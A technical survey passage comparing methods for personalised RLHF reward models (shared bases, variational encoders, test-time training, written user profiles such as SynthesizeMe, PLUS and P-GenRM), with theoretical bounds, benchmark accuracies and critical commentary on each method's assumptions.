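All these methods assume that people differ only in how they weight a fixed set of scores. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces P-ShareLoRA, which adapts the network itself to each user. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a network's weight matrix frozen and adds the product of two narrow matrices to it. All users share one of these matrices, B, which fixes the directions in which the network may change. Each user has their own version of the other, W_u, which sets that user's changes along those directions.

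This is more flexible but needs far more data per person. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a rank of eight, W_u has 32,768 numbers, and a network has many such matrices.

| Method | What each user has | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| *LoRe* | K weights, non-negative and summing to one | Every taste is a blend of the shared functions |
| PReF | K weights of either sign | Tastes are weighted sums of shared functions, and several people judge each pair |
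| Reward features | K weights of either sign | Tastes are weighted sums of shared functions |
| *PAL* | K weights, non-negative and summing to one | Every user's ideal point lies among the prototypes |
| Meta Reward Modeling | K weights, reached in a few steps from a common start | New users resemble seen users closely enough for the start to help |
| P-ShareLoRA | A matrix for each adapted part of the network | Users' changes to the network share a few directions |

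### How many raters and how many pairs

A developer who can afford 10,000 comparisons must decide whether to get them from 100 people or from 1,000. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* gives a bound that bears on this. Let m raters judge n pairs each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between a model's average loss on these pairs and its true average loss over the whole population is at most

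(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(s²/n + b²))], where g = ln(2/δ)

Here δ is the chosen probability of failure, s² is the variance of the loss across one rater's pairs, averaged over raters, and b² is the variance of the average loss between raters. Collecting more pairs per rater shrinks only s²/n. Reducing the b² term requires more raters, because even unlimited data from 100 people can't show how the rest of the population differs from them.

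For a loss scaled from 0 to 1, with s² = 0.04, b² = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.043 with 100 raters and 100 pairs each. Unlimited pairs from the same 100 raters would lower it only to 0.042. With 1,000 raters and ten pairs each, it is 0.011.

For a fixed number of pairs, the bound is smallest when every pair comes from a different rater. These methods can't go that far, because one pair isn't enough both to fit a rater's weights and to test them. In practice, it makes sense to recruit more raters once each has supplied enough pairs to fit the weights. The result also assumes that raters are a random sample of the people the model will serve, which hired labellers rarely are. For a model chosen by training, the bound gets looser as the set of candidate models grows, so if everyone agrees, a personalised model needs more data than a pooled one, with no benefit.

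In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) bound how much reward a user loses under the resulting policy because the reward model estimates their taste from only N_p pairs. They also prove that no method can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than √(K/N_p), so halving the guaranteed loss takes four times as many pairs. Their method comes within a factor of √K of this rate when the shared functions are linear. The same kind of guarantee holds for a new user whose weights are fitted while the shared functions stay fixed.

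Sharing a basis helps because there is less to learn. Up to logarithmic factors, the complexity in the analysis grows with DK + NK when N users share a basis, and with ND when they share nothing. With D = 4,096, K = 6 and N = 1,000, that is about 31,000 compared with 4.1 million.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. Every user's true reward must be an exact weighted sum of the same K functions, and the rewards must determine those functions up to a rotation. The training pairs must cover the kinds of response a good policy would produce, and the seen users' weights must spread over all K directions. If no seen user cares about warmth either way, the training data contain no information about that preference, and a new user who does care has no learned function to represent it.

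Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for ideal points. With enough seen users, the number of pairs needed per person is proportional to K, rather than to D as in earlier theory without prototypes. For new users, the expected error has two parts: one of about √(K/m) for m pairs from the new user, and one of about √((D² + DK²)/N), which falls only as the number of seen users grows. "Enough" seen users means on the order of D², or about 17 million for D = 4,096. The theorem leaves out constants, so that figure is only a guide, but no preference dataset comes near it. The proof also assumes that the shared map is linear and that users compare responses spread evenly in all directions, whereas two chatbot answers to one prompt are usually much alike.

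Liu and colleagues find that when people's tastes are not exactly low-rank, an error remains that more pairs per user cannot remove. The error depends on how much of the variation between users falls outside the shared directions, and it vanishes only if none does. Their guarantee also depends on the size of W_u. With many users, the number of pairs each must supply grows with K times the width of the matrix, whereas in Park and colleagues' result it grows with K alone.

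### Tests on simulated users and real people

The main test of reward features used simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs. This allows 8,192 possible users. After ten comparisons between responses from each of 500 new users, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of their choices. If likes and dislikes are equally common, perfect prediction was impossible, because identifying a user takes 13 bits and ten choices provide at most ten bits. Accuracy rose with the number of raters in training, as the theory predicts.

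The same experiment tested whether a basis has to be learned from data with user labels. The researchers took an ordinary pooled reward model and refitted only its final layer to each new user's ten pairs. The refitted models did no better than the original. They conclude that features learned without user labels miss what people disagree about. Overfitting could also explain the result, because the final layer has far more than 32 weights.

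GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten choices in their prompts, predicted at chance level. Both models date from 2024, and a taste for adverbs is an unusual preference to infer, so this result is weak evidence of how well current models infer ordinary tastes.

A second experiment used existing reward models in place of human users, eight on one dataset and ten on another. The method trained on all but one of them, then adapted to the one left out using 50 pairs. It matched or beat the pooled model in most cases, but only on pairs where at least three of the models disagreed with the majority.

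Chen and colleagues tested *PAL* on the data that Li and colleagues had used for P-RLHF, Reddit TL;DR with simulated length preferences. With two prototypes, it predicted 92.8% of seen users' choices, and 91.6% of new users' choices after ten pairs from each. P-RLHF reached 91.0% and 55.3%, but it received no pairs from the new users, so the 36-point gap for new users is mostly due to those ten pairs. PAL's accuracy for seen users shows that two shared components are enough for this data, so P-RLHF's two-cluster variant probably did poorly because of how it was trained.

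On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated images, *PAL* beat the best earlier reward model by about two points on test pairs that the earlier model had not seen. But Chen and colleagues note that it could do so with a single prototype, and so with no personalisation. They attribute this to the strict instructions given to annotators in such datasets, which lead people to apply the instructions instead of their own taste.

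*LoRe* used PersonalLLM, Reddit TL;DR and PRISM, and split the users in each dataset into seen and unseen groups. PRISM had 643 seen and 643 unseen users, with fewer than four training examples per person on average. *LoRe* reported higher accuracy than both a pooled model and *PAL* on all three datasets, but a later replication reports a preprocessing bug, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

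Using Llama-3 8B, P-ShareLoRA correctly predicted 74.65% of the real choices made by the five busiest Reddit TL;DR labellers, compared with 73.25% for the best earlier method. With GPT-J, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. These gains are small, and the labellers supplied far more data than an ordinary user would.

Of these, only PReF had new people judge answers written for them. It first learned a basis from 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a liking for concise answers. Then 28 volunteers each chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. In the other 15, the choice was between an answer straight from GPT-4o and a version personalised with those weights. Volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

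So a basis learned from simulated people can carry over to real ones. The 67% may not all come from personalisation, though, because the alternative was GPT-4o's default answer and some of the changes may have pleased nearly everyone. Rewriting the same answers with another volunteer's weights would have separated the effect of personalisation from that of general improvement.

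## Inferring the user from a few choices

PReF fitted its volunteers' weights by running an optimiser on each person's 15 choices. An encoder avoids this step. It is a neural network that turns a handful of a user's preference pairs into a representation of the user, which the reward model uses in place of a stored vector. Developers train one encoder for everybody, so adding a new user requires no retraining. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) timed two encoders at 0.2 and 0.6 milliseconds per new user, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for *PAL*, *LoRe* and PReF, which adjust a user's weights step by step. These timings leave out the time a language model takes to process the pairs, which all these methods require first.

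An encoder can get at most 15 bits from 15 choices. But it can learn from earlier users which tastes are common and how people's choices reflect them, so a few choices may be enough to identify a new user's likely taste.

### Variational Preference Learning

Several later methods build on Variational Preference Learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues published in 2024. In VPL, a language model converts each prompt and response into a vector. A small network then merges the vectors of the chosen and rejected responses in each pair into one. An attention layer learns how much weight to give each pair and combines the pairs into a single summary of the user.

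The encoder uses this summary to output a probability distribution over a latent (unobserved) vector z, which represents the user's taste. The distribution has a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each number in z. The more clearly the user's choices reveal a taste, the smaller s should be. To score a new response, the model draws a z from this distribution, appends it to the vector for the prompt and response, and passes the result to a final network that outputs the reward r(x, y, z).

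Training needs several choices from the same person. Some of them, C_u, go to the encoder, and the model has to predict another, in which the user preferred y₁ to y₂. Averaged over users, training maximises

E[ln σ(r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z))] − β · KL(q(z | C_u) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term is the Bradley-Terry fit, averaged over draws of z from the encoder's distribution, q(z | C_u). It trains the encoder and the reward model together, so the encoder learns the summary that best helps predict the user's other choices.

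The second term is a penalty with weight β, separate from the penalty on the policy. It measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior, N(0, I), a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every dimension. For one dimension, the divergence is

½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

The divergence is 0 when μ = 0 and s = 1, and 0.82 nats, or about 1.2 bits, when μ = 1 and s = 0.5. Its average across users is an upper limit on how much information z carries about their choices. The penalty therefore discourages the encoder from storing unnecessary information in z, such as irrelevant details of the pairs. On larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues also found it essential to repeat each training choice four or eight times, with a different sample of the user's other choices each time.

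The early results looked strong. On UltraFeedback-P with two simulated users, VPL with GPT-2 correctly predicted 74.75% of choices, compared with 49.84% for a pooled model. With four users, the figures were 61.49% and 53.48%. Distributional preference learning, an earlier method, reached only 49.57% with two users. It estimates how widely rewards vary across the population, but not what a particular user wants.

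The test favoured VPL in two ways. Its two users disagreed on every pair, so VPL needed only one bit to tell them apart. The encoder's input also came from a small fixed pool of questions, 100 for GPT-2 and 16 for Llama 2, and each user answered two to eight of them. An encoder can learn what each answer to a familiar question implies without learning to interpret an unfamiliar pair. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a fixed pool and hope to relax this, so that VPL could use preferences people express in ordinary conversation.

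They also tested how well the encoder handles inconsistent users by reversing some of the choices it received. VPL still beat the pooled model when a quarter were reversed, and matched it when half were, which leaves no information about the user.

### Choosing informative questions

A distribution over z can be used to choose which questions to ask a user. VPL picks the set of questions whose answers have the highest mutual information with z, so they are expected to reduce uncertainty about z the most. Suppose a new user is equally likely to be one of two types. If one type picks the first response 90% of the time and the other type picks it 10% of the time, the answer gives 0.53 bits of information about the user's type. If both types pick it 90% of the time, the answer gives no information about the type, however confidently the model can predict it.

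Poddar and colleagues found that choosing questions this way took half as many queries as choosing them at random to reach the same performance. They tested this on simulated control tasks such as the maze, so the results are not direct evidence about language models.

### Posterior collapse

VPL can end up making nearly the same predictions for every user. In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained it with two Llama 3 models on four simulated types of user. It correctly predicted 57.03% of choices with the three-billion-parameter model and 57.14% with the eight-billion one, compared with 57.07% and 57.40% for pooled models. The encoder gave every user practically the same distribution, with μ near 0 and s near 1. This failure is called posterior collapse. The posterior, the distribution over z given the user's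 choices, falls back to the prior, so z carries no information about the user.

Kim and Kim suggest two causes. The reward model can predict many choices from the prompt and response alone, so it can improve the first term of the objective without z. The encoder also has to compress several long texts into one short vector, and at first its output is too erratic to be useful. Once the reward model ignores z, the encoder learns nothing from the first term. Only the penalty still affects it, and the penalty is smallest when the encoder outputs the prior for every user.

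VPL can collapse even when the penalty is tiny. Kim and Kim tried values of β from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and with four types of user it collapsed at all of them. At 3 × 10⁻⁶, a divergence of 10 adds only 0.00003 to the loss, whereas raising the predicted probability of each recorded choice from 57% to 62% would lower it by 0.084. An informative z would therefore reduce the loss far more than the penalty increased it, so the more likely problem is that training never finds one.

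Scarce data make collapse more likely. In *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026) study training in which each person's data stay on their own device. They argue that with so few samples in one place, the penalty dominates the fit. They replace the fixed prior with a mixture of other users' distributions, which pulls a user with little data towards similar people instead of towards zero. For one of their two language models, they also hide that model's own judgement of the responses in half of the training steps, so that the prediction has to come from z. But as written, their formula uses z to adjust the scores of options A and B by amounts that do not depend on what the responses say. It is hard to see how this could represent a taste for one kind of response.

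One test for collapse is to count active units, the numbers in z whose means vary noticeably between users. With four types of user, VPL had no active units. But a representation can differ between users without helping to predict what they choose. With two types of user and β = 3 × 10⁻⁶, about 90% of VPL's units were active, yet its accuracy was 62.37% and 62.66%, almost the same as the pooled models' 62.25% and 62.59%.

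### Opposite choices, opposite representations

Kim and Kim found another sign of collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in every pair a user had judged. The swapped record describes someone with the opposite preferences. A collapsed encoder gave both records the same distribution. In a run that had not collapsed, μ changed sign and s stayed the same, which makes sense because the swap reverses the evidence without changing the amount of it.

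Their method, Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL), trains the encoder to behave this way. Write μ′ and s′ for the output on the swapped record, and ℓ and ℓ′ for ln s² and ln s′². SPL adds to the training loss a multiple of

½(1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η · ½(1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

where cos is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones, and η sets the balance between the terms. The sum is zero when μ′ points directly away from μ and ℓ′ points the same way as ℓ. An encoder that outputs the same nonzero mean for both records incurs the maximum of 1 on the first term.

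SPL also lets the distribution over z take more complicated shapes than a bell curve, by shifting and stretching each drawn z twice. The shift depends on the part of the encoder's output that changes sign under swapping, and the stretch depends on the part that stays the same. SPL then uses z to rescale and shift the numbers in the response's vector, whereas VPL appends z to that vector.

With four types of user, SPL predicted 61.56% of choices on the smaller Llama model and 62.21% on the larger, four to five points more than the pooled models. Between 82% and 96% of units were active. With two types, the gain was only about one point. Adding the swap rule alone to VPL on the smaller model raised accuracy only from 57.03% to 57.56%. On the larger model, the more flexible distribution alone reached 59.10%, and adding the swap rule raised this to 62.14%.

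The swap rule assumes that every choice reflects taste. If a user has consistently chosen correct answers over wrong ones, the rule treats the swapped record as that of someone who likes errors, but a real user with that record would more likely be mistaken about which answers are correct.

### How the encoders did in other groups' tests

Group Preference Optimization (GPO), published by Zhao, Dang and Grover in 2023, predates VPL and models groups of users. As Poddar and colleagues describe it, the model takes a few samples from one group as context and learns that group's preferences over a fixed list of answers to a question. It introduces adaptation to a group from examples alone, but it wasn't built to score long responses. Later researchers have used it as a baseline for personalised reward models.

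Other groups have found little benefit from GPO, VPL or SPL. The table's results on UltraFeedback-P and PersonalLLM come from *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model with half a billion parameters. Those on PRISM and Reddit TL;DR come from Lee and colleagues. The results for new users come from *PerSPL*, in which Xu and colleagues used real choices from Chatbot Arena and simulated users for HelpSteer2, a set of responses that people rated on five qualities.

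| Test | Pooled model | GPO | VPL | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback-P, two types | 49.9% | 50.5% | 50.2% | 52.7% |
| UltraFeedback-P, four types | 58.4% | 55.4% | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| PersonalLLM | 48.8% | 50.3% | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| PRISM | 60.1% | – | 59.2% | – |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 pairs per seen user | 60.9% | – | 57.7% | – |
| HelpSteer2, new users | 63.2% | 66.4% | – | – |
| Chatbot Arena, new users | 78.1% | 77.7% | – | – |

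With two types of user, VPL scored 74.75% in its original test but 50.2% in Wang and colleagues' test, even though they ran the released code and tuned it as recommended. They suggest that a compact vector loses too much information about the user. The original test's small, fixed pool of questions could also explain the drop, if the users in their test judged more varied pairs.

Accuracies from different papers are not comparable, even when the dataset has the same name. On PersonalLLM, a pooled model scores 48.8% in Wang and colleagues' test but about 90% in Lee and colleagues' test, presumably because the two teams selected different pairs.

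### Uncertainty about a user

Lee and colleagues' method, Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), combines an encoder with a reward basis. The encoder only has to place the user among a few shared reward functions, so it needs less information from each person. VRF also assigns lower confidence when those functions give a response different scores.

Each of the user's pairs gives its own estimate of their taste, with mean μ_i and standard deviation s_i. VRF combines these by weighting the more precise estimates more heavily:

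μ_u = Σ(μ_i / s_i²) / Σ(1 / s_i²), s_u² = 1 / Σ(1 / s_i²)

Suppose taste has one dimension, and one pair gives an estimate of +1 with a variance of 0.5 while another gives −1 with a variance of 2. Combining them gives a mean of 0.6 and a variance of 0.4. The variance would also be 0.4 if both estimates were +1, so s_u reflects how much evidence there is but not whether it conflicts.

Conflict has an effect at the next step. Each shared reward function has its own distribution in the same space, and the user gives more weight to functions whose distributions are close to theirs. Someone with mixed evidence ends up between several functions. If those functions disagree about a new pair, VRF makes a less confident prediction:

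P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

Here m is the weighted average of the functions' reward gaps for the pair, and v is their weighted variance. If two equally weighted functions give gaps of 3 and −1, then m = 1 and v = 4. The predicted chance is 65%, compared with 73% from the average gap alone. The adjustment never changes which response the model favours, but during training it reduces the influence of pairs on which the functions disagree.

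On PRISM's real users, VRF predicted 61.8% of choices correctly, against 60.1% for the pooled model and 60.8% for *PAL*. On Reddit TL;DR, with 150 training pairs per seen user, it reached 62.9%, two points above the pooled model. VRF's confidence was also more accurate on PRISM, where the average gap between predicted probabilities and how often the predictions came true was 0.027, compared with 0.084 for the pooled model. On the 150-pair Reddit data, VRF's gap was slightly larger than the pooled model's, at 0.122 against 0.116.

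### Values from survey answers

An encoder can take survey answers as input instead of preference pairs. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses them to infer a person's values, on the grounds that values carry over between tasks better than preferences between particular responses. Its encoder adapts VPL, with a swap rule to prevent collapse, and outputs a distribution over 32 numbers. VISTA then refines the distribution's mean in 100 small steps to fit the person's own answers. A second network converts the result into a steering vector, which is added to the internal state of a frozen Llama 3 model to change its answers.

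The main data come from the World Values Survey, in which 5,652 people in the United States and Britain each answered about 130 questions on topics such as religion, politics and immigration. A model might improve simply by receiving any plausible set of values. To check that the model was using information about the individual, the researchers ran a shuffled-user test, in which they gave it another respondent's representation. The model predicted held-out answers 8.7 points more accurately with the person's own representation than with someone else's. For *PAL*, the difference was 6.6 points.

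Across all World Values Survey questions, steering was 2.6 points more accurate than putting the same answers in the prompt. The two methods were about equal on those that divided respondents, and on PrimeX, a survey of 858 Americans' opinions and beliefs about the world. The encoder had not trained on PrimeX, so what it learned about values did transfer to new questions and people. Steering raised accuracy on PrimeX overall, but lowered it by 3.7 points on answers where the respondent agreed with the majority.

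VISTA also selects which questions to ask and when to stop. It picks the question whose answer should reveal most about the answers it has to predict, rather than about z as a whole. It stops when the expected information from the best remaining question falls below a set fraction of that from the first. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after about eight of 131 questions on average and kept 93.5% of the gain from a person's full set of answers. A standard adaptive questionnaire, which places everyone on a single scale, never kept more than about 42%. On PrimeX, VISTA used a quarter of the available questions to get 62.5% of the gain, and the standard method did about equally well.

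These are predictions of survey answers. The researchers note that stated values are only modestly related to behaviour, so a good fit to survey answers may not carry over to choices between chatbot responses.

### Test-time training

Instead of using an encoder, one could paste the user's past choices into the reward model's prompt. Wang and colleagues tested whether the predictions of reward models trained this way depend on which response the user chose in each past pair. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on those pairs, so that the labels described a user with the opposite taste. On average, 86% of the predictions that had been correct before the swap stayed the same.

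The models did use the past pairs. On UltraFeedback-P with two types of user, including the pairs raised the smaller model's accuracy on the training data from 48% to 97%, but its accuracy on test data was only 53%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned shortcuts, such as recognising a user by the questions they had asked before. The two models had half a billion and one billion parameters, so larger models may do better.

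Their alternative, Preference-Aligned Test-Time Training (P-TTT), stores the choices in some of the model's weights. For each past pair, let k⁺ and k⁻ be the model's internal activations at the end of the chosen and the rejected response. P-TTT changes a weight matrix from its shared value W₀ to

W_u = W₀ + η Σ v(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

The sum is over the user's past pairs, η is a step size, and v is a direction derived from the layer that outputs the reward. A new response scores higher if its activations resemble those of responses the user chose, and lower if they resemble those of responses the user rejected. A user vector fitted by gradient descent works much the same way, but P-TTT also trains the rest of the network so that these similarities predict users' other choices.

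Wang and colleagues prove that, in a simplified, single-block model, reversing every label reverses the user's effect on the predicted reward gap. In their experiments, the reversal changed 78% of correct predictions with P-TTT, compared with 14% when the past choices were put in the prompt. With the smaller model, P-TTT correctly predicted 75.4% of choices with two types of user (against 69.6% for the best rival), 64.0% with four (against 60.5%) and 61.3% on PersonalLLM (against 58.2%). It was also at least 1.7 times as fast as putting the past choices in the prompt, because the model does not have to process them again for every new response. All the users were simulated and perfectly consistent, so it is unclear how well the method works with real people's contradictory choices.

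### Learning from responses that nobody compared

Responses are easier to collect than comparisons, which take up users' time. *PerSPL*, by Xu and colleagues (a different group from VISTA's), therefore supplements these comparisons with a shared pool of single responses that have no user, label or paired alternative. It represents users by weights on a reward basis, as *LoRe* does, and predicts which of the pooled responses each user would like.

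To do so, PerSPL has to compare scores across prompts, but ordinary training doesn't make them comparable. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. The model ranks both pairs correctly, but the chosen response to the second prompt scores far below the rejected response to the first. PerSPL penalises the square of each pair's average score, which pulls both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5.

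PerSPL then uses each user's labelled pairs to estimate how likely that user is to choose a response with a given score. It labels the responses with confident estimates as liked or disliked, discards the rest, and trains a fresh model on both the real and guessed labels. It repeats this several times. The guessed labels raised accuracy for seen users by 0.5 to 1.8 points when the penalty was used, but lowered it by 2.9 to 6.5 points otherwise.

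On Chatbot Arena, PerSPL correctly predicted 81.0% of new users' choices, compared with 78.4% for *LoRe* and 78.1% for the pooled model. The test had 571 comparisons from 38 people, about 15 each, so PerSPL's advantage is less than one extra correct prediction for every two people. On Reddit TL;DR, PerSPL beat the best earlier method by less than one point.

The guessed labels contain no new information about the user, because they come from a model that has seen only that user's real choices. They may instead help the model learn how responses vary. In a test on PersonalLLM with 20% of the real labels reversed, the extra responses added 3.2 points when they came from the same language models as the labelled pairs, and 0.7 points when they all came from other models.

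## Describing the user in words

A written profile describes the user in ordinary language, which both the user and the developer can read, unlike the numbers an encoder produces from the user's choices. The profile, for example "prefers short answers and dislikes small talk", goes into the reward model's prompt along with the question and the response, so the u in r(x, y, u) is a piece of text. Usually a language model writes the profile from the user's past choices or conversations. Adding a new user requires no training run, and users can correct mistakes they find in their profiles.

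Suppose a woman asks a chatbot why her bread came out flat. Response A gives the most likely cause and one fix in two lines, while response B explains fermentation and goes through six causes. A reward model scores both out of ten on three criteria and takes a weighted average. Her invented profile is "Works in a bakery and reads answers on her phone between customers. Wants one thing to try."

| Criterion | Response A | Response B | Weight without the profile | Weight with the profile |
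|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 8 | 8 | 40% | 40% |
| Depth | 4 | 9 | 40% | 10% |
| Brevity | 9 | 3 | 20% | 50% |

B scores higher than A without the profile, 7.4 to 6.6, but A scores higher with it, 8.1 to 5.6. If she has since left the bakery and now teaches baking, she can delete both sentences from the profile, and B scores higher again.

### SynthesizeMe

The hard part of writing a profile is working out why the user made each choice, since brevity, tone and correctness may all explain the same one. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) has a language model guess the reasons and then test the guesses on the user's other choices.

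SynthesizeMe gives a language model one of the user's past pairs of responses without indicating which one the user chose. The model writes down which response this user might prefer and why, and SynthesizeMe discards the explanation if the prediction is wrong. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's pairs and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts held-out choices. The language model condenses that set into a persona, a short description of the user. SynthesizeMe then adds the persona to the prompt and searches for the past pairs that most improve prediction. The finished prompt contains the persona and those pairs.

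The check is weak when a user has supplied little data. If it uses three choices, reasoning that contains no information about the user has a 1 in 8 chance of predicting all three, and ten independent attempts have about a 74% chance of producing at least one that does. SynthesizeMe can therefore keep an invented trait that happened to fit the choices.

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from the data of 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM participants. They kept users with at least five preference pairs, questions that GPT-4o-mini rated as open to personalisation, and pairs on which five language models disagreed about the better response. The median number of pairs per user is 7 in the Chatbot Arena part and 22 in the PRISM part.

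Ryan and colleagues mainly tested SynthesizeMe with a judge, a language model that predicts which of two responses the user will prefer. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 as judge, the full prompt, containing a persona and selected examples, raised accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.0% on PRISM. But the examples did just as well without the persona, at 62.0% and 57.8%, and the persona alone scored slightly below the judge with no information about the user. Personas were more useful to an eight-billion-parameter judge when they were written with instructions tuned on the larger model. On Chatbot Arena, the persona alone then raised accuracy from 53.7% to 59.2%, and adding examples raised it to 61.6%. These figures have margins of error of about four points.

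The personas were also rather generic. PRISM participants had written down what they wanted from a chatbot, so Ryan and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each persona strongly matched the statement of the participant it described. Of the personas written by the 70-billion-parameter model, 56% did, compared with 46% to 47% when personas were paired with a random participant's statement. Most of the agreement must come from wishes that many people share, such as accuracy and clear structure.

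### PLUS

SynthesizeMe leaves the language model that writes the persona unchanged. PLUS, which Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) present in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, trains the writer. A summariser reads a few of the user's past choices and writes a summary z, with a limit of 50 or 100 words. A reward model then uses z to predict another choice, in which the same user preferred y₁ to y₂. The summariser's own reward is

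ln σ(r(x, y₁, z) − r(x, y₂, z))

which is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the user's actual choice. A summary that leads to a prediction of 80% earns −0.22, and one that leaves the prediction at 50% earns −0.69. Reinforcement learning makes the more useful kind of summary more common. Training alternates between the two models, so the reward model learns to use the summaries while the summariser learns what the reward model needs.

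In a toy dataset, half the users preferred text about cats and half preferred text about dogs. Before training, one of the summariser's summaries described a liking for short, factual information, which did not help predict the user's choices. After training, the summaries identified the preferred animal. Nam and colleagues then tested the system on users who preferred birds or rabbits, which were not in the training data. PLUS predicted 93.7% of their choices, compared with 72.5% for a reward model that had the past choices in its prompt and 44.8% for VPL.

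On UltraFeedback-P with two types of user, PLUS reached 69.4%, against 58.1% for a pooled model and 59.6% for a model with the user's past choices in the prompt. It did about as well as a reward model given a correct description of each user's type (69.1%). With four types, PLUS reached 62.1%, well below the 70.6% reached with the correct description. Summaries by GPT-4o, a stronger model that was not trained for this task, gave only 59.3% with two types, even with a larger reward model.

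Profiles can also come from conversations without comparisons, which matters because a chatbot usually gives one answer at a time. When Nam and colleagues removed the rejected responses from the past examples, PLUS still predicted 68.3% of choices with two types of user. But the remaining examples were all responses the user had preferred, whereas an ordinary chat log also contains answers the user disliked.

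The training rewards a summary only for helping prediction, so the summary need not be true. The two models could come to use a phrase that predicts well for reasons unrelated to its ordinary meaning, which would mislead a user who read it. A penalty for moving away from the original language model discourages this, but Nam and colleagues found that a weaker penalty worked better on PRISM and the pets data.

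Nam and colleagues report mixed results on PRISM. For participants in the training data, PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices in new conversations, compared with 59.8% for the pooled model. For 308 new participants, PLUS predicted 59.7% and the pooled model 62.9%, even though written profiles should help new users most, since a profile needs no stored vector. They attribute this to the dataset being small relative to the variety of its users.

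They also gave the summaries to GPT-4o, and its personalised answers for new participants beat its default answers 72% of the time. These answers were judged by a reward model, not by people. The model received each participant's survey ratings of qualities such as creativity and factuality, and a model of this kind predicted only 62.3% of new participants' real choices. Some of the summaries would also suit almost anyone, such as one that described a preference for "a balanced response between detail and brevity".

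### P-GenRM

The same person may want a brief answer while driving and a full one at a desk. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the reward model write a new profile for every question. The model reads the question and three of the user's past choices, describes what the user probably wants, lists weighted criteria, and scores each response against them. When one PRISM participant asked for music recommendations, the model gave helpfulness a weight of 30 out of 100 and factual correctness 20. When the same person asked about moral responsibility, it added openness to philosophical discussion as a criterion, with a weight of 15. The model also set the weight for safety, which was 5 both times, so a developer who wants safety to count equally for everyone cannot leave that weight to the generated profile.

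P-GenRM starts by imitating a filtered set of evaluations written by OpenAI's o3 model. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward of

0.5 · p + o

where o is 1 if the response that the user chose gets the higher score and 0 otherwise. The number p, between 0 and 1, is another language model's rating of how well the criteria cover the preferences that the user had stated. Where no statement existed, a language model made one up from the user's past choices. A last stage of training concentrates on difficult pairs.

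Any single profile may be a bad guess, so P-GenRM can write several for the same question and average the resulting scores. It can also use the preferences of similar users. Before deployment, it converts existing users' profiles into vectors and sorts them into 50 clusters, then adjusts each cluster's centre, or prototype, to help predict its members' choices. When a user asks a question, P-GenRM finds the nearest prototype and scores the responses again as that user's closest neighbours in the cluster would. The final score is the sum of the average across the user's own profiles and the average across the neighbours, so the neighbours together count as much as the user.

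The table gives accuracies on PersonalRewardBench that Zhang and colleagues measured with the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no information about the user | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe prompt | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Pooled reward model, retrained with SynthesizeMe prompts | 69.8% | 62.8% |
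| P-GenRM, one profile | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 32 profiles | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 profiles and 8 neighbours | 75.9% | 68.1% |
| P-GenRM, 8 neighbours only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

The pooled model, which has no information about the user, beats the judge with a SynthesizeMe prompt by 6 to 9 points. It was trained on thousands of choices from the same two sources, so it learned what their users tend to like. P-GenRM does better than the pooled model. Most of the gain from its extra scoring doesn't depend on other users, since using 32 profiles works almost as well as using 16 profiles and 8 neighbours. Using neighbours alone does worse than the pooled model.

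P-GenRM also needs three past choices. It predicted 59.8% of choices on Chatbot Arena with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. Someone who has made only one or two choices would be better off with the pooled model. If each choice is further evidence of the user's taste, it is odd that the third adds eight points and the fourth adds nothing.

### Demographic descriptions

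A service may know a user's age, country or politics before the user has compared any responses, and average preferences differ between such groups. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 language models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55.

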